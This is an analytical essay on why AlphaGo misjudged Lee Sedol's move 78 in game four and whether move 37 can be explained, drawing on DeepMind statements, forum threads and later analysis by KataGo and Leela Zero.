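AlphaGo answered Lee's wedge, move 78, by playing K10, which let White's surrounded stones escape. It still estimated its chance of winning at around 70%, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87, four turns later. These figures come from messages Hassabis posted on Twitter on the day of the game, and DeepMind has disclosed little else about what the program computed during those moves. The figures suggest that AlphaGo misjudged the fight for several turns in a row, which is a different failure from not predicting move 78.

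### Hassabis's three messages

While the game was still going on, Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well" until it became confused on move 87, and that the team was now in trouble, according to Hall's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*. In a second message, Hassabis placed the mistake earlier, at move 79, and wrote that AlphaGo "only came to that realisation on around move 87". He explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant "the output of #AlphaGo value net", which, as WGBH quotes him, "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87".

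The timing of the fall in win rate comes from AlphaGo's own data. The judgement that move 79 was a mistake can't have come from the win rate, which was still high at that point. Someone must have analysed the position, as Kim did on the American stream when he looked at L10, or run another search. AlphaGo's search only looks forward from the current position, so at move 87 it produced a lower estimate of AlphaGo's chances without identifying move 79 as the cause.

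A win rate of 70% before move 79 was also reasonable if L10, which was still available, would have kept Black comfortably ahead. AlphaGo's error was to estimate much the same chances after K10.

### What happened on the board

| Move | Point | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| White 78 | L11 | Wedged between K11 and M11 |
| Black 79 | K10 | Supported K11 from below |
| White 80 | M10 | Extended from N10 towards the wedge |
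| Black 81 | L12 | Put the wedge in atari |
| White 82 | K12 | Left the wedge in atari and pushed between K11 and L12 |
| Black 83 | N8 | Blocked White's central stones from below |
| White 84 | O9 | Went round the block and took a liberty from four Black stones on the right |
| Black 85 | P8 | Blocked again, further out |
| White 86 | P9 | Put the four Black stones in atari |
| Black 87 | Q9 | Extended them out of atari |

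In the game record, the four stones at O10, O11, P10 and Q10 had one liberty left, and move 87, at Q9, was the only move that kept them on the board, so it was not the blunder that the first message might suggest. An Younggil also considered AlphaGo's moves 83 to 85 appropriate.

Taken literally, Hassabis's figures come from the value network alone, which is hard to reconcile with a fall that began only at move 87. White's move 86 was an atari, one of the first replies a search would try, so AlphaGo had almost certainly evaluated the resulting position while choosing move 85. If the value network had rated that position badly, the win rate from the whole search would already have started to fall at move 85. Hassabis wrote "around" in his second message, so the fall may have begun slightly before move 87. Or he may have used "value net" loosely to mean the win rate from the whole search, which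 could drop once the search had followed the fight a few moves further.

Hassabis did not say how far the estimate fell. AlphaGo played on until move 180, and the published version resigned only when the win rate from its whole search fell below 10%. If the match version used the same rule, its estimate was still at least 10% after the fall at move 87. DeepMind's September 2016 commentary on game four may give win rates for the moves between 78 and 87.

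AlphaGo spent about a minute on move 79, at K10. One participant in apetresc's thread had thought the move came even faster than usual, but another linked to a chart of thinking times that showed it was played at AlphaGo's normal pace. The chart also showed a longer search before move 87. The participant concluded that AlphaGo did not slow down for a surprising move, but might do so when its evaluation changed suddenly. Under the published rule, AlphaGo searches longer when the most-visited move does not have the highest average value. This would have the effect the participant described, since such a mismatch is likely when the move AlphaGo has been favouring starts to look bad.

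### Did AlphaGo lose because it had not expected the wedge?

Google gives move 78 "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played", and a participant in apetresc's thread recalled Hassabis saying in an interview that the chance was lower. The figure is presumably the policy network's prior. Many people concluded that AlphaGo lost because it had not predicted the wedge. David Ormerod of Go Game Guru suggested, more technically, that the search had pruned the decisive line because it seemed irrelevant. The published search never removes a legal move, but it can try a move so rarely that the effect is much the same.

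By move 79, though, the wedge was already on the board, so AlphaGo did not need to predict it. A low prior for L11 could explain why AlphaGo allowed the wedge with move 77, but it does not directly explain why AlphaGo preferred K10 to L10 as a reply. DeepMind has not published the priors for those two replies. L10 was an atari, and a network that learned from human games would probably have given it a fairly high prior. If so, AlphaGo searched L10, the correct reply, at some length and still rated K10 higher.

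The best defence of the popular explanation is that AlphaGo was badly prepared for the wedge. One participant in apetresc's thread argued that because AlphaGo reuses earlier searches, it would have a lot of analysis to build on after an expected move, but after the wedge it had little more than what it could do in its own thinking time.

A rough calculation supports the first part of this. Suppose that AlphaGo used the published settings, that White's leading reply to move 77 had a prior of 0.3, and that the wedge looked 0.1 worse for White (five percentage points of win rate). After three million simulations of White's replies, the search would have tried the wedge about eight times. If Lee then thought for five minutes while AlphaGo ran 60,000 simulations a second, that would have risen to about 22. The published version adds a position to its tree only after about 40 visits, so AlphaGo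 might not have compared any replies to the wedge before Lee played it. If the softmax temperature raised the wedge's prior, as one reading of the 2016 paper implies, the count could have reached several hundred, still very few among millions of simulations.

AlphaGo could have run two-thirds of those 21 million simulations on the position after a well-predicted reply. With a minute of its own time added, it would have had about 17.6 million simulations for its next move, compared with 3.6 million after the wedge.

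This is a disadvantage, but it would not have reduced AlphaGo's search depth much. If the search has to seriously consider about three moves at each step, five times as many simulations let it look only one or two moves further ahead. AlphaGo must also have faced many positions with little analysis to reuse because Lee had replied quickly, and its play did not collapse each time.

The stronger objection is that later searches should have removed the disadvantage. After K10, AlphaGo searched the same fight again at moves 81, 83 and 85, and it could reuse its earlier results whenever Lee played a reply it had examined. These searches could have lowered its estimated win rate, but by Hassabis's account the estimate fell only around move 87. The participant with the chart made a similar argument, that more time at move 79 would probably not have helped because the position stayed unclear too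 deep into the search tree. A lack of preparation may have made K10 more likely, but it does not explain why the estimate stayed too high for four turns.

### What DeepMind's researchers thought had gone wrong

Tracy's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* quotes DeepMind's Hassabis as saying on the day, "We're not sure what happened yet." Silver spoke in general terms, in remarks published by the Korean news site beSUCCESS. He said that because AlphaGo improves by playing itself, it is hard to predict where "holes in its knowledge" will occur, but a strong player might push it into one. He added that internal tests alone are a poor way to find such weaknesses.

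Two months later, Tian Yuandong, a Facebook researcher who had built a rival program called DarkForest, suggested several causes. In *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (2016), he reports that DarkForest's policy network ranked the wedge 31st among White's moves. DarkForest searched only the top three or five, so it would never have examined the wedge. AlphaGo's search could reach such a move, but Tian thought it had explored the wedge little before Lee played it and that a minute was then too short to search deeply enough.

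He also suspected the value network. In DeepMind's published training method, it learned from games that policy networks played without search. Such networks often make elementary mistakes about which groups live and die, so the wrong side can win, and a value network that learns from these results may be just as unreliable about life and death. The match version learned from games played with a fast search, which weakens Tian's argument, but such a search can also miss a difficult escape.

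Rollouts may have failed to correct the value network, even though Tian considered them especially useful in complicated fights. White's escape after K10 may have depended on a few exact moves. If the simulated games usually missed one of them, most would have ended with White's stones dead and Black winning. The value network and the rollouts would then both have overestimated Black's chances, and averaging them would not have helped.

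Huang gave DeepMind's most specific account in a talk at Leiden on 29 June 2016. According to a listener's notes in wineandgolover's thread, his slide on game four listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. The first was the horizon effect, an error that occurs when the decisive consequence lies deeper than the search has reached. The second was a weakness in the value network, whose training set might have had too few similar positions. The slide ended with a note that the latest version had fixed the problem anyway.

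The horizon effect is a possible explanation even though only eight moves separate 79 from 87 and Silver later said that the match version searched to a depth of about 50 moves. A search reaches that depth only along the lines it visits most. White's best replies could have been close to the root and still have received few visits, particularly if they had low priors.

One participant in apetresc's thread argued that this kind of sampling should not count as reading, because it leaves unchecked gaps. Another replied that human reading is incomplete too. They disagreed mainly about the word "reading", but the first participant was right that a very large number of simulations does not guarantee that the search has examined the one reply that matters.

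Huang's two causes also depend on each other. AlphaGo would not have needed a deeper search if its value network had evaluated White's escape correctly, and a deeper search could have made up for the network's error. DeepMind could separate the two effects by giving the match version an hour to search the position after move 78. If it switched to L10, lack of depth was a large part of the problem. If it still chose K10, DeepMind could replace only the value network with a later one and repeat the usual one-minute search.

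The fix does not show which network was at fault. The listener thought that DeepMind had mostly just trained AlphaGo more, which could have improved both. A better policy network would direct the search to White's best replies sooner, and a better value network would lower its estimate of Black's chances before the search had worked out the danger. A correct answer in this position is also weak evidence that AlphaGo would answer correctly in others. Someone in the audience asked Huang how many more weaknesses like this one AlphaGo had, but the listener recorded no answer.

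The wedge's low prior may still have mattered through its effect on training, rather than on the search at move 79. The value network learned from AlphaGo's own games, in which the policy network guided the search. If the policy network gave very low priors to moves like L11, those games would seldom have included them, and the value network would rarely have trained on positions where a large territory collapsed in this way. That would explain the shortage of similar positions noted on Huang's slide. Nobody has published the training data that would confirm this, but this version of the popular explanation at least avoids the objection that the wedge was already on the board at move 79.

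### "Delusions"

Silver discussed such failures again in Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver*, recorded not long after Lee's retirement, and by then he called them "delusions". He described a delusion as a hole in AlphaGo's knowledge that could last for tens of moves, and said one developed in about one game in five, including game four. He attributed these errors to the human data, the search, and the algorithm itself. This list is broader than Huang's, but Silver did not say which source was responsible in game four.

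Silver's remedy was more reinforcement learning, in which the program plays against itself and learns from the results. If AlphaGo rates a position as winning but keeps losing from it, training lowers its estimate for similar positions. Silver acknowledged that correcting one error can create another, but expected the program to improve overall. His account fits the listener's impression of how DeepMind had fixed the problem.

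Silver had predicted a 4–1 result before the match, based on the one-in-five figure. Tian notes that the team had rated the match version at 4,500, which implied that it would win at least 99% of its games against Lee and should have won the match 5–0. Tian suggested that the rating was misleading because it came entirely from games between versions of AlphaGo, which might all share the same weakness. Silver's prediction was correct, but one match is a weak test of the one-in-five figure. If each game had an independent 20% chance of a delusion, five games would contain exactly one about 41% of the time and none about 33% of the time.

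A delusion is also hard to recognise while it is happening. Silver told the Lex Fridman Podcast that during game five the team was convinced AlphaGo was having another, because it kept predicting a win in a position they thought had gone terribly wrong. They realised only in the last few moves that AlphaGo had been right. Fan and colleagues write that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4" when it lost a group early in game five. The team could not have distinguished the two cases by the win rate alone, since a steady, high win rate was wrong for several turns in game four but right throughout game five.

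### Why were the moves after 87 so weak?

AlphaGo played some of its worst moves of the match between moves 87 and 101. Ormerod considered them typical of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. Hall quotes Mile Gu, an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University, who attributed them to AlphaGo's goal of maximising its chance of winning. According to Gu, when every sensible move has a low chance of winning, AlphaGo turns to moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent finds the one correct reply.

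An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a quiet move gives Black a 20% chance of winning. A threat wins at once if White ignores it, but leaves Black with a 17% chance if White answers correctly. If White ignores the threat in 10% of the simulations, its average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 25%, so it looks better than the quiet move. As the search continues, it should send more simulations to White's correct answer, and the threat's average should fall towards 17%. Gu's explanation therefore works best when White's correct answer is hard for the search to find.

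Some of AlphaGo's moves had easy answers. Move 97, for example, put a stone at C4 between two White stones, and Lee's reply at C5 left it with a single liberty. A better explanation for a move like this is that AlphaGo chose moves by their effect on its chance of winning, not on the score. A human who is behind still tries to avoid small losses, because the opponent may make a mistake later and every point could then matter. But when AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was already low, a small loss could change it too little for the search to favor a sound move over a wasteful one.

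The horizon effect may also have contributed. When a program makes a threat and the opponent answers it, the bad outcome is two moves further away and may temporarily lie beyond the search's depth. AlphaGo's stones on the right may be an example. It saved the four stones with move 87, then extended them with R9, S9 and T9 at moves 89, 93 and 101. The chain grew to eight stones, and Lee captured all of them with move 176. Some of these extensions may have had other purposes, so only AlphaGo's principal variations could show whether it expected the stones to live.

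AlphaGo may not yet have been losing badly, though all three explanations assume it was. Go Game Guru's commentary put Lee ahead only by move 92, and An Younggil named Black's move 105 as the one that finally lost the game. If An was right, AlphaGo could still have won after its win rate fell, and its weak moves lost it that chance. The lower estimate would then have contributed to the loss by making AlphaGo play as if ordinary moves could no longer win. AlphaGo also played well again at moves 131 to 141, when it was still behind, so a losing position did not always produce bad moves.

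### Was AlphaGo "confused" or "pressured"?

In his first message, Hassabis dated the confusion to move 87, but AlphaGo's estimate was probably more accurate then than on its previous four turns. If "confused" means that AlphaGo misjudged the position, the word fits moves 79 to 85 better. Fan's meaning is closer to a sudden collapse of the win rate, since he cites the steady win rate in game five as a sign that AlphaGo was not confused there. The word can also describe how the later moves looked to people. Because it can mean any of these three things, Hassabis's clarification that he meant only the value network's output is more useful than the word itself.

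Janjevic quotes him as saying at the press conference that AlphaGo had been doing well, but that because of Lee's fantastic play "it was pressured into some mistakes". A participant in apetresc's thread found this odd, because a program does not feel pressure and would probably make the same mistake again if Lee repeated his moves. AlphaGo's search was partly random, though, so it might have played differently. It was not short of time either, as it spent its usual minute on move 79. "Pressured" makes more sense as a description of the board, where the wedge created several threats at once and left Black with few adequate replies.

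Another participant suspected that Hassabis had changed his wording to give Lee more credit, and had not seen him call move 79 a mistake since. DeepMind did not drop the word entirely. In his running account of the match, Hassabis reports that commentators noted Lee's brilliant move 78, "followed by a mistake by AlphaGo at move 79".

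## What do later Go programs say about the two moves?

KataGo, a free Go program that anyone can run on the game records, rates move 37 as good and move 78 as a move that should have failed. It is much stronger than the version of AlphaGo that played Lee. But it rates other moves for Black about as highly as move 37, so it is hard to call move 37 decisive. Few of the published results include the network and search size used, so most are hard to repeat.

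### How KataGo learned to play

KataGo started from random moves and improved by playing against itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes a 19-day training run of 4.2 million games on at most 28 GPUs. Volunteers have continued the training since November 2020, contributing more than 106 million games according to KataGo's training site.

KataGo's search chooses moves with much the same formula as AlphaGo's, but without rollouts. The larger difference is in the priors. The policy network in AlphaGo's match version learned to predict human moves, while KataGo's learns to predict how its own search will divide simulations among the moves. If an odd-looking move works in the search, training raises the prior for moves like it.

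For that to happen, the search has to try odd-looking moves in the first place. During training, KataGo adds random noise to the priors of the available moves. It also guarantees a minimum number of visits to any of these moves that it has tried at least once:

minimum visits = √(2 × prior × total simulations)

If the noise lifts a move's prior to 2%, a search of 1,000 simulations visits it at least six times. Wu added this rule because a good move could get a poor first evaluation and never be tried again. (In AlphaGo's search, an unlucky rollout could have caused the same problem for P10, the point of move 37.) KataGo then removes most of the extra visits from the training data, unless the move turned out well.

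KataGo also estimates the score and who will own each intersection on the board. The score estimate is useful for checking old games because a win rate near 100% barely changes when the leader loses a few points.

According to KataGo's introduction for users, training since June 2020 has included some outside data, which helps with positions that come up in human games but not in self-play. Anyone who wants a verdict free of human influence can use older networks trained without it.

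Lantz reports in *go lives* that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo had a two-stone head start in three games against KataGo in 2026, and that he lost the first and won the other two.

### Move 37

KataGo's main developer wrote online in 2025 that a recent network gives move 37 (P10) a prior of about 25% before any search. The evaluation hardly changes at move 37 or over the next two or three moves, and both players had other options that were about equally good.

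Another participant in that discussion, who did not claim to be an expert player, reported that KataGo rates P10 as very good but not the best move, and Lee's reply at P11 as the best answer. The developer said only that Lee's reply was fine. AI Sensei's 2019 review, in which KataGo plays one exchange elsewhere before P10, fits both accounts. If that exchange gains a little, playing P10 immediately is slightly inaccurate, even though KataGo also plays P10 afterward. None of these sources gives the size of the difference.

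The equally good alternatives are much stronger evidence against the word "decisive" than the steady evaluation is. If AlphaGo had played one of them, its chances would have been about the same. The evaluation already assumed good play, so even a brilliant move need not raise it.

KataGo's favorable evaluation of P11 also makes it unlikely that Lee's reply lost him the game. That agrees with Redmond, who blamed later slack moves, and with the report that Lee's first regret was a move at the lower left.

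KataGo cannot measure how move 37 affected Lee. A move can make an opponent lose time and confidence without being better than the alternatives. The participant who called P11 the best answer thought this psychological effect was the main effect of move 37, and pointed out that even a random move can unsettle someone.

There is good reason to trust KataGo on this kind of position. Its developer says that modern programs are strongest when many moves are plausible and no sharp fight is under way. He considers the variations after P10 fairly obvious, and says the hard part is judging which resulting shapes will be worth more over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals in 2016 did not expect this kind of exchange to be good in such a position.

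Someone could use KataGo to replace "about equally good" with a number in an afternoon. The program lets the user restrict the search to a chosen move, so it could evaluate P10, Redmond's P7 and a few other candidates with the same number of simulations each. Repeating this with several networks would show how much the answer depends on the network. A gap of a few tenths of a point would mean AlphaGo could have played a conventional move and lost almost nothing, while a gap of three points in favor of P10 would give some support to Hassabis's word "decisive".

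### Move 78

In AI Sensei's 2020 review, KataGo keeps a comfortable lead as Black after the wedge. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, an article from a Go school, puts AlphaGo's lead before the wedge at roughly ten points and says the move should not work by the standards of today's programs. Neither source gives the network, the search size or the reply that keeps Black ahead, but their conclusion matches that of the professionals who refuted the wedge with L10.

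If Black really was ten points ahead, Lee's remark that he had no other move makes sense. A quiet move would have left him on course to lose by about that much, so he risked little by starting a fight he could not read to the end.

The most detailed published test used Leela Zero, a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaGo Zero's method. The 2018 forum post *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero for analysis* reported results from a 10-block network. (A block is a group of layers, and KataGo's 2020 network had 20 blocks.) Leela Zero ran about five million simulations from the position after move 77. It estimated Black's win rate at above 80% and never tried the wedge.

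The author then placed the wedge on the board and had Leela Zero choose Black's replies, while White followed Lee's moves. Even after a million simulations, Leela Zero played K10, as AlphaGo had, and it kept matching AlphaGo's moves until move 83, where AlphaGo had played N8. In a search of two million simulations, Leela Zero ranked L15 first for most of the search but finally chose L14. Two copies of Leela Zero then finished the game, also with two million simulations a move. Black won by resignation when White's win rate fell below 10%.

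A strong amateur who read the analysis was disappointed that Leela Zero had missed L10, since some human commentators had found it. He recalled that other programs had found it too, but couldn't remember which ones.

Leela Zero had never trained on human games, so a program can overlook the wedge or answer it at K10 without human training data. This weakens the idea that AlphaGo went wrong only because its policy network imitated people. Human data could still have contributed to AlphaGo's error, because two programs can make the same mistake for different reasons.

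The finished game is harder to interpret, and one game between two copies of a small network is weak evidence. Black won despite K10, which suggests that K10 may not have lost the game by itself and that N8 was a further mistake. An Younggil, however, had considered N8 appropriate. The network had also just failed to find White's most dangerous move in five million simulations, so it could easily have missed White's best continuation when it played White.

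There are three candidates for the point where AlphaGo lost the game: move 79, which Hassabis named; move 83, where Leela Zero differed; and move 105, which An named. Listing KataGo's estimated score after every move from 77 to 105 would show where Black lost the ten points.

Some professionals had reportedly said that the wedge would have worked if White had played G11 first. A reader of the Leela Zero post asked whether the program's analysis supported this, but nobody in the thread answered. KataGo could compare playing L11 at once with playing G11 first. If Black's lead disappeared in the second case, Lee's idea was right, but he played it one move too early.

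KataGo's evaluation of move 78 is somewhat less trustworthy than its evaluation of move 37, because the wedge started a large, sharp fight that a brief search might misjudge. KataGo's developer says that sharp, precise calculation is the weakest part of modern programs, and that professionals still sometimes outcalculate them. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says that Go networks in general handle very large groups and capturing races relatively poorly. AI Sensei's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns about ladders and *seki*, a standoff in which neither side can safely capture the other. However, Kim and the other professionals reached the same conclusion as KataGo by reading out variations, which makes a shared error less likely.

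### How likely was a professional to play either move?

DeepMind's one-in-ten-thousand figures came from a network trained mainly on amateur games. In July 2024, KataGo's developers released an extra network that predicts human moves, which anyone can use to make a similar estimate for professionals. Users can set it to imitate a particular rank or the professionals of a particular period. No published estimate for move 37 or move 78 seems to exist, but the guide to KataGo's analysis engine includes instructions for producing one.

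For move 37, the user would load the first 36 moves of game two in order and ask for the human network's probabilities. KataGo normally ignores earlier moves, and the user would need to change this setting because people's choices depend on what their opponent has just played. A single evaluation is enough, preferably averaged over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The estimate is the probability at P10. For move 78, the user would load the first 77 moves of game four and read the probability at L11.

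A setting of 2013 or 2014 would be safer than 2016, because the 2016 setting also draws on games from surrounding years, including some after professionals had begun to copy AlphaGo. The announcement thread *KataGo v1.15.x* describes a very sharp change in one common opening move as the setting passes through 2017 and 2018. The network also has a setting for 9-dan players from before this change, which would be the closest match to the strong amateurs in AlphaGo's training data. If that setting also gave P10 about 0.01%, it would be independent support for DeepMind's figure.

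If the network's training games included the match in Seoul, it might give P10 a high probability because it has memorized that game. One could test this by changing a few stones in a distant corner and seeing whether the probability drops sharply.

Very small probabilities would be unreliable in any case. In the announcement thread, the developer doubted how far anyone could trust the network when it gives a very low probability to a move that was played. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players’ Moves*, found that adjusting the network's probabilities for distance from the previous move made its play more human. P10 was diagonally next to Lee's last stone, while L11 was far from AlphaGo's last stone at F17, so the adjustment could affect the two estimates quite differently.

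The estimate for the wedge would probably be too low. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* likens the network's predictions to a top player's first instinct, without any reading, but Lee chose the wedge after searching for a way out. KataGo's guide suggests correcting for the lack of reading by lowering the probability of moves that its normal search rates as bad. If the search finds that L10 refutes the wedge, this correction would wrongly lower the estimate further, since even An missed L10 while he was watching.

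### Why KataGo's numbers can't explain AlphaGo's choice

A recent KataGo network gives P10 a prior of about 25%, while AlphaGo's gave it about 0.01%. Both figures could be accurate, because AlphaGo's network predicted what a strong amateur would play, whereas KataGo's predicts what KataGo's search will favour.

Facebook AI (2019) trained another self-play program, ELF OpenGo, on 20 million games. The program stopped getting better at predicting professionals' moves after less than a tenth of the training time, but it kept getting stronger at Go.

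If all the available moves had the same average evaluation, each program's search would divide its visits roughly in proportion to the priors, so KataGo would give P10 about a quarter of its visits and AlphaGo would give it about one in ten thousand. KataGo's developer concluded that P10 is an intuitive option for the network and not a discovery of deep search. That is a fair description of KataGo, but AlphaGo's policy network ranked the move very low, so AlphaGo needed the search to select it.

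AlphaGo's evaluations may also have differed from KataGo's. AlphaGo must have rated P10 above the moves with higher priors, whereas KataGo rates several moves about equal. Perhaps AlphaGo detected a tiny advantage, which would have been enough for it to choose P10. It may also have overrated P10 and chosen a good move partly by mistake. Running KataGo for longer would give a better estimate of how good P10 is, but it would not help decide between these two possibilities.

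The same problem arises with AlphaGo's reply to the wedge. Leela Zero also chose K10, but the two programs may have had different reasons. One might have hardly searched L10, while the other searched it thoroughly and misjudged the result. The forum poster who ran the Leela Zero test linked to its search logs, which may show how many visits L10 received, and DeepMind's files contain that number for AlphaGo.

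## Could anyone give an explanation that matches what AlphaGo computed?

Nobody has shown that any explanation of move 37 matches AlphaGo's calculations, and only DeepMind has the data to check. With the match version's networks and search logs, someone could test the usual strategic explanations fairly quickly, and some might partly match. It is less clear whether a complete explanation could be short enough to put into words, and Go players disagree about this.

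### Three ways an explanation could match

An explanation passes a *cause test* if it identifies something that made AlphaGo choose the move. For example, if AlphaGo chose P10 because of distant stones, it should rate P10 lower when those stones are removed.

In a *prediction test*, someone uses the explanation to predict what AlphaGo would play in slightly different positions. Their predictions should be more accurate than those of an equally strong player who has not heard the explanation.

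A *blind test* checks whether the explanation helps an expert tell the good move from bad ones that look similar, when the expert does not know who played the move or who won.

Fan's commentary on game two contains a typical explanation to try these on. *Learning to Play* (2026) quotes him as writing that move 37 "casts an invisible net across the board". Stated as a testable claim, this means that AlphaGo chose P10 because the stone worked with Black's other stones to control the centre, and that an ordinary move such as P7 would have done this less well.

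The image of a net is too vague to test on its own. In *Renewal*, Fan used almost the same image for AlphaGo's move 40 in game five, but he also named the groups that the stone connected and described the weakness of each. Someone testing the net explanation for move 37 would first have to add that kind of detail.

### Did the distant stones cause the choice?

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, measured how much stones depend on each other by removing them and reading the value network's new estimate. For P10 and one distant stone, such as the one AlphaGo added at the bottom with move 29, the calculation would be

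interaction = v(both stones) − v(P10 only) − v(distant stone only) + v(neither)

Here *v* is the logarithm of the ratio of Black's estimated chance of winning to White's. It is zero in an even position, and a change of 0.04 near zero corresponds to about one percentage point of win rate.

Suppose the four values are 0.20, −0.10, 0.05 and −0.15 (invented numbers). P10 adds 0.15 when the distant stone is in place but only 0.05 when it is missing, so the interaction is 0.10. A result near zero would mean that P10 changed the value network's estimate by about the same amount with or without the distant stone. P7 would need the same calculation, because a distant stone that helped both moves equally would not explain why AlphaGo preferred one of them.

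To account for the search as well, DeepMind would have to repeat it without the distant stone and see whether P10 still received the most visits.

Fan's commentary reports, from DeepMind's data, that AlphaGo was not considering P10 only a few moves before playing it and had predicted a different move. It found P10 only when Lee played move 36. This is strong evidence against the idea that AlphaGo had been preparing the shoulder hit since moves 13 and 15. It is weaker evidence against the net explanation, which could still describe why P10 was attractive once White had a stone at Q11 to press.

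The word "discovered" doesn't necessarily mean that AlphaGo had rated P10 poorly earlier. Because P10 had a low prior, the search may not have visited it at all while it was still several moves deep in the tree. Fan gives no visit counts, and it is unclear whether the "different move" AlphaGo expected was Lee's or its own.

### Would the explanation predict other moves?

If P10 was good because it helped Black control the centre, adding a White stone at K10 and a Black stone somewhere harmless should make P10 less attractive relative to P7. Strengthening a corner that was already settled should change little. Someone could write down 50 such forecasts and then run the searches to check them.

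The only published result of this kind is very small and comes from a different program. In AI Sensei's review, KataGo plays one exchange elsewhere and then P10, so it still chose the move after one small change to the position. That is consistent with the net explanation, but also with most other explanations.

Strategic descriptions can also be poor guides to AlphaGo's evaluations. In the third self-play game, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang thought White was playing with masterful lightness while dragging Black around the board, and they called the game "totally one-sided". Fan then told them that AlphaGo gave White a win rate of 51.5%. He does not specify whether this figure came from the value network alone or the whole search. Gu and Zhou may well have described the style of play correctly, but they thought White's advantage was much larger than AlphaGo's evaluation indicated.

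### Would it have helped before the result?

When Fan first saw move 37, he wrote, "Here?! This goes beyond my understanding." He added that a human would never dare to play it because it was too difficult to estimate. He also told *Wired* that after about ten seconds he saw how the stone fitted in. Both can be true, because seeing that a stone connects with others is much easier than judging whether the connection is worth the territory it gives up. The net explanation helps only with seeing the connection.

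Knowing how AlphaGo worked did not solve this problem either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a recollection by Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo and watched the games from DeepMind's London office. Lucas Baker, who understood both Go and the program, was explaining the games to the staff there. Move 37 surprised him, and he spent some time trying to work out why AlphaGo had chosen it. Lanctot recalls that for the next hour or two the group was unsure how the game would go and was "discussing and rationalizing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be".

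Researchers could still run a blind test without anything from DeepMind. They could rotate the board and alter a few stones so that players would not recognise the game, then show P10 alongside a fifth-line shoulder hit that KataGo evaluates as bad, with an equally fluent explanation about the centre for each move. If players rated both moves highly, the explanation would be persuasive without being informative. If they rated only P10 highly, that would show the explanation was good advice about Go, but AlphaGo could still have chosen the move for another reason.

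### The case that words cannot explain it

KataGo's main developer doubts that anyone could practically explain move 37 in words. In the 2025 online discussion of the move, he argued that choosing it depends mainly on judging which shapes will be better over the next 50 to 100 moves, which he considers a matter of intuition. He thinks a verbal explanation would mostly stop people from asking further questions without giving them a real answer. If today's professionals judge such positions differently, he expects that they learned to do so mainly by practicing with programs rather than from reasons they could state.

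Another player in the discussion called all the existing accounts hand-waving stories made up after the fact. He expected the next stronger program to overturn them, and thought the only way to understand such moves was to play a lot.

The developer's argument is strong for positions like this one, where many moves are reasonable, small advantages add up slowly, and no single sequence decides whether P10 was better than P7. The other player's version is too broad. Kim Myungwan found the refutation of Lee's wedge during game four, before anyone knew the result, and other players could check it move by move. Sharp fights can often be explained this way because one sequence decides whether a group escapes.

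*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that understanding a move means breaking it into steps small enough for a human to follow. Some strategies may have no such breakdown, and the paper gives move 37 as an example without showing that it has none. The paper also calls the move the "decisive strategic pivot" of the game, which KataGo's evaluation contradicts.

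### The case for explanations in words

Players have learned from AlphaGo, sometimes through short explanations. For example, Baker and Fan describe its early invasion of a corner at the point on the third line from both edges. Players had avoided this invasion in the opening because the textbook sequence that followed gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out the last exchanges of that sequence, so it kept the territory and gave the opponent less influence. A professional had already tried the idea in an official game by April 2017. An amateur can understand and apply this reason without knowing anything about neural networks.

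In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver said that the idea behind move 37 had likewise become "part of Go knowledge", but he gave no figures. Counting fifth-line shoulder hits in professional games before and after 2016 would be a simple check, although players could copy the move without being able to explain it.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by professionals and found that players learned after they could observe the reasoning of Go programs, and not just their moves. This is good evidence that explanation matters. But because Go programs show their reasoning mainly as win rates and continuations, it supports explaining moves with diagrams more than with phrases like "invisible net".

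Fan, Gu and Zhou's analysis of White's move 136 in the third self-play game shows how well diagrams can work. The move seemed to give away points, and the three players wondered why Black had not pushed through and cut in response. AlphaGo's data contained a 69-move continuation after that cut, ending in a narrow win for White. The players spent several hours studying the alternatives. Zhou found a way for Black to capture three White stones, but they concluded that White would still do well. Their analysis comes closer to passing the cause test than anything published about move 37, because the continuation came from AlphaGo itself and the players could look for flaws in it.

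They did not manage this for every move. Fan writes that they reached no definite conclusion about White's strange move 20, and he says of a later fight that "sadly we cannot see its internal variations". Although Fan was an adviser inside DeepMind, he apparently had only part of the record of what AlphaGo computed.

### What researchers have found inside Go networks

Researchers have tried to read explanations directly from Go networks, but only from networks other than AlphaGo's. For *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) studied the value network of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's self-play program. They trained other networks to imitate it using only part of the board, then estimated how strongly each existing stone combined with a new one. Players ranked 4 dan also marked these relationships by hand. Their answers and the estimates had an overlap of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical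 answers, yet the players gave the maps of the estimates an average rating of 3.7 out of 5.

The maps contained no words, so the players who looked at them supplied the reasons, such as that one stone helped another to escape. The method also relied partly on regions of 10 by 10 or 13 by 13 points, which makes it less suited to testing a claim about the whole board.

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) looked inside two Go-playing networks for the concepts that human players have words for. They collected about 10,000 games with comments by human reviewers, and fed the positions to ELF OpenGo's policy network and to another trained to imitate human moves. They then trained *probes*, simple models that use a network's internal numbers to predict whether the reviewer's comment contained a particular word.

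A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Both networks scored 0.91 for "pincer", a standard attack near a corner, but only about 0.65 for "cut". Patterns that the researchers could define by a fixed rule, such as a row of four stones, averaged 0.96 or higher. The researchers wrote no such rule for influence, the concept the net explanation depends on most, because they considered it too vague.

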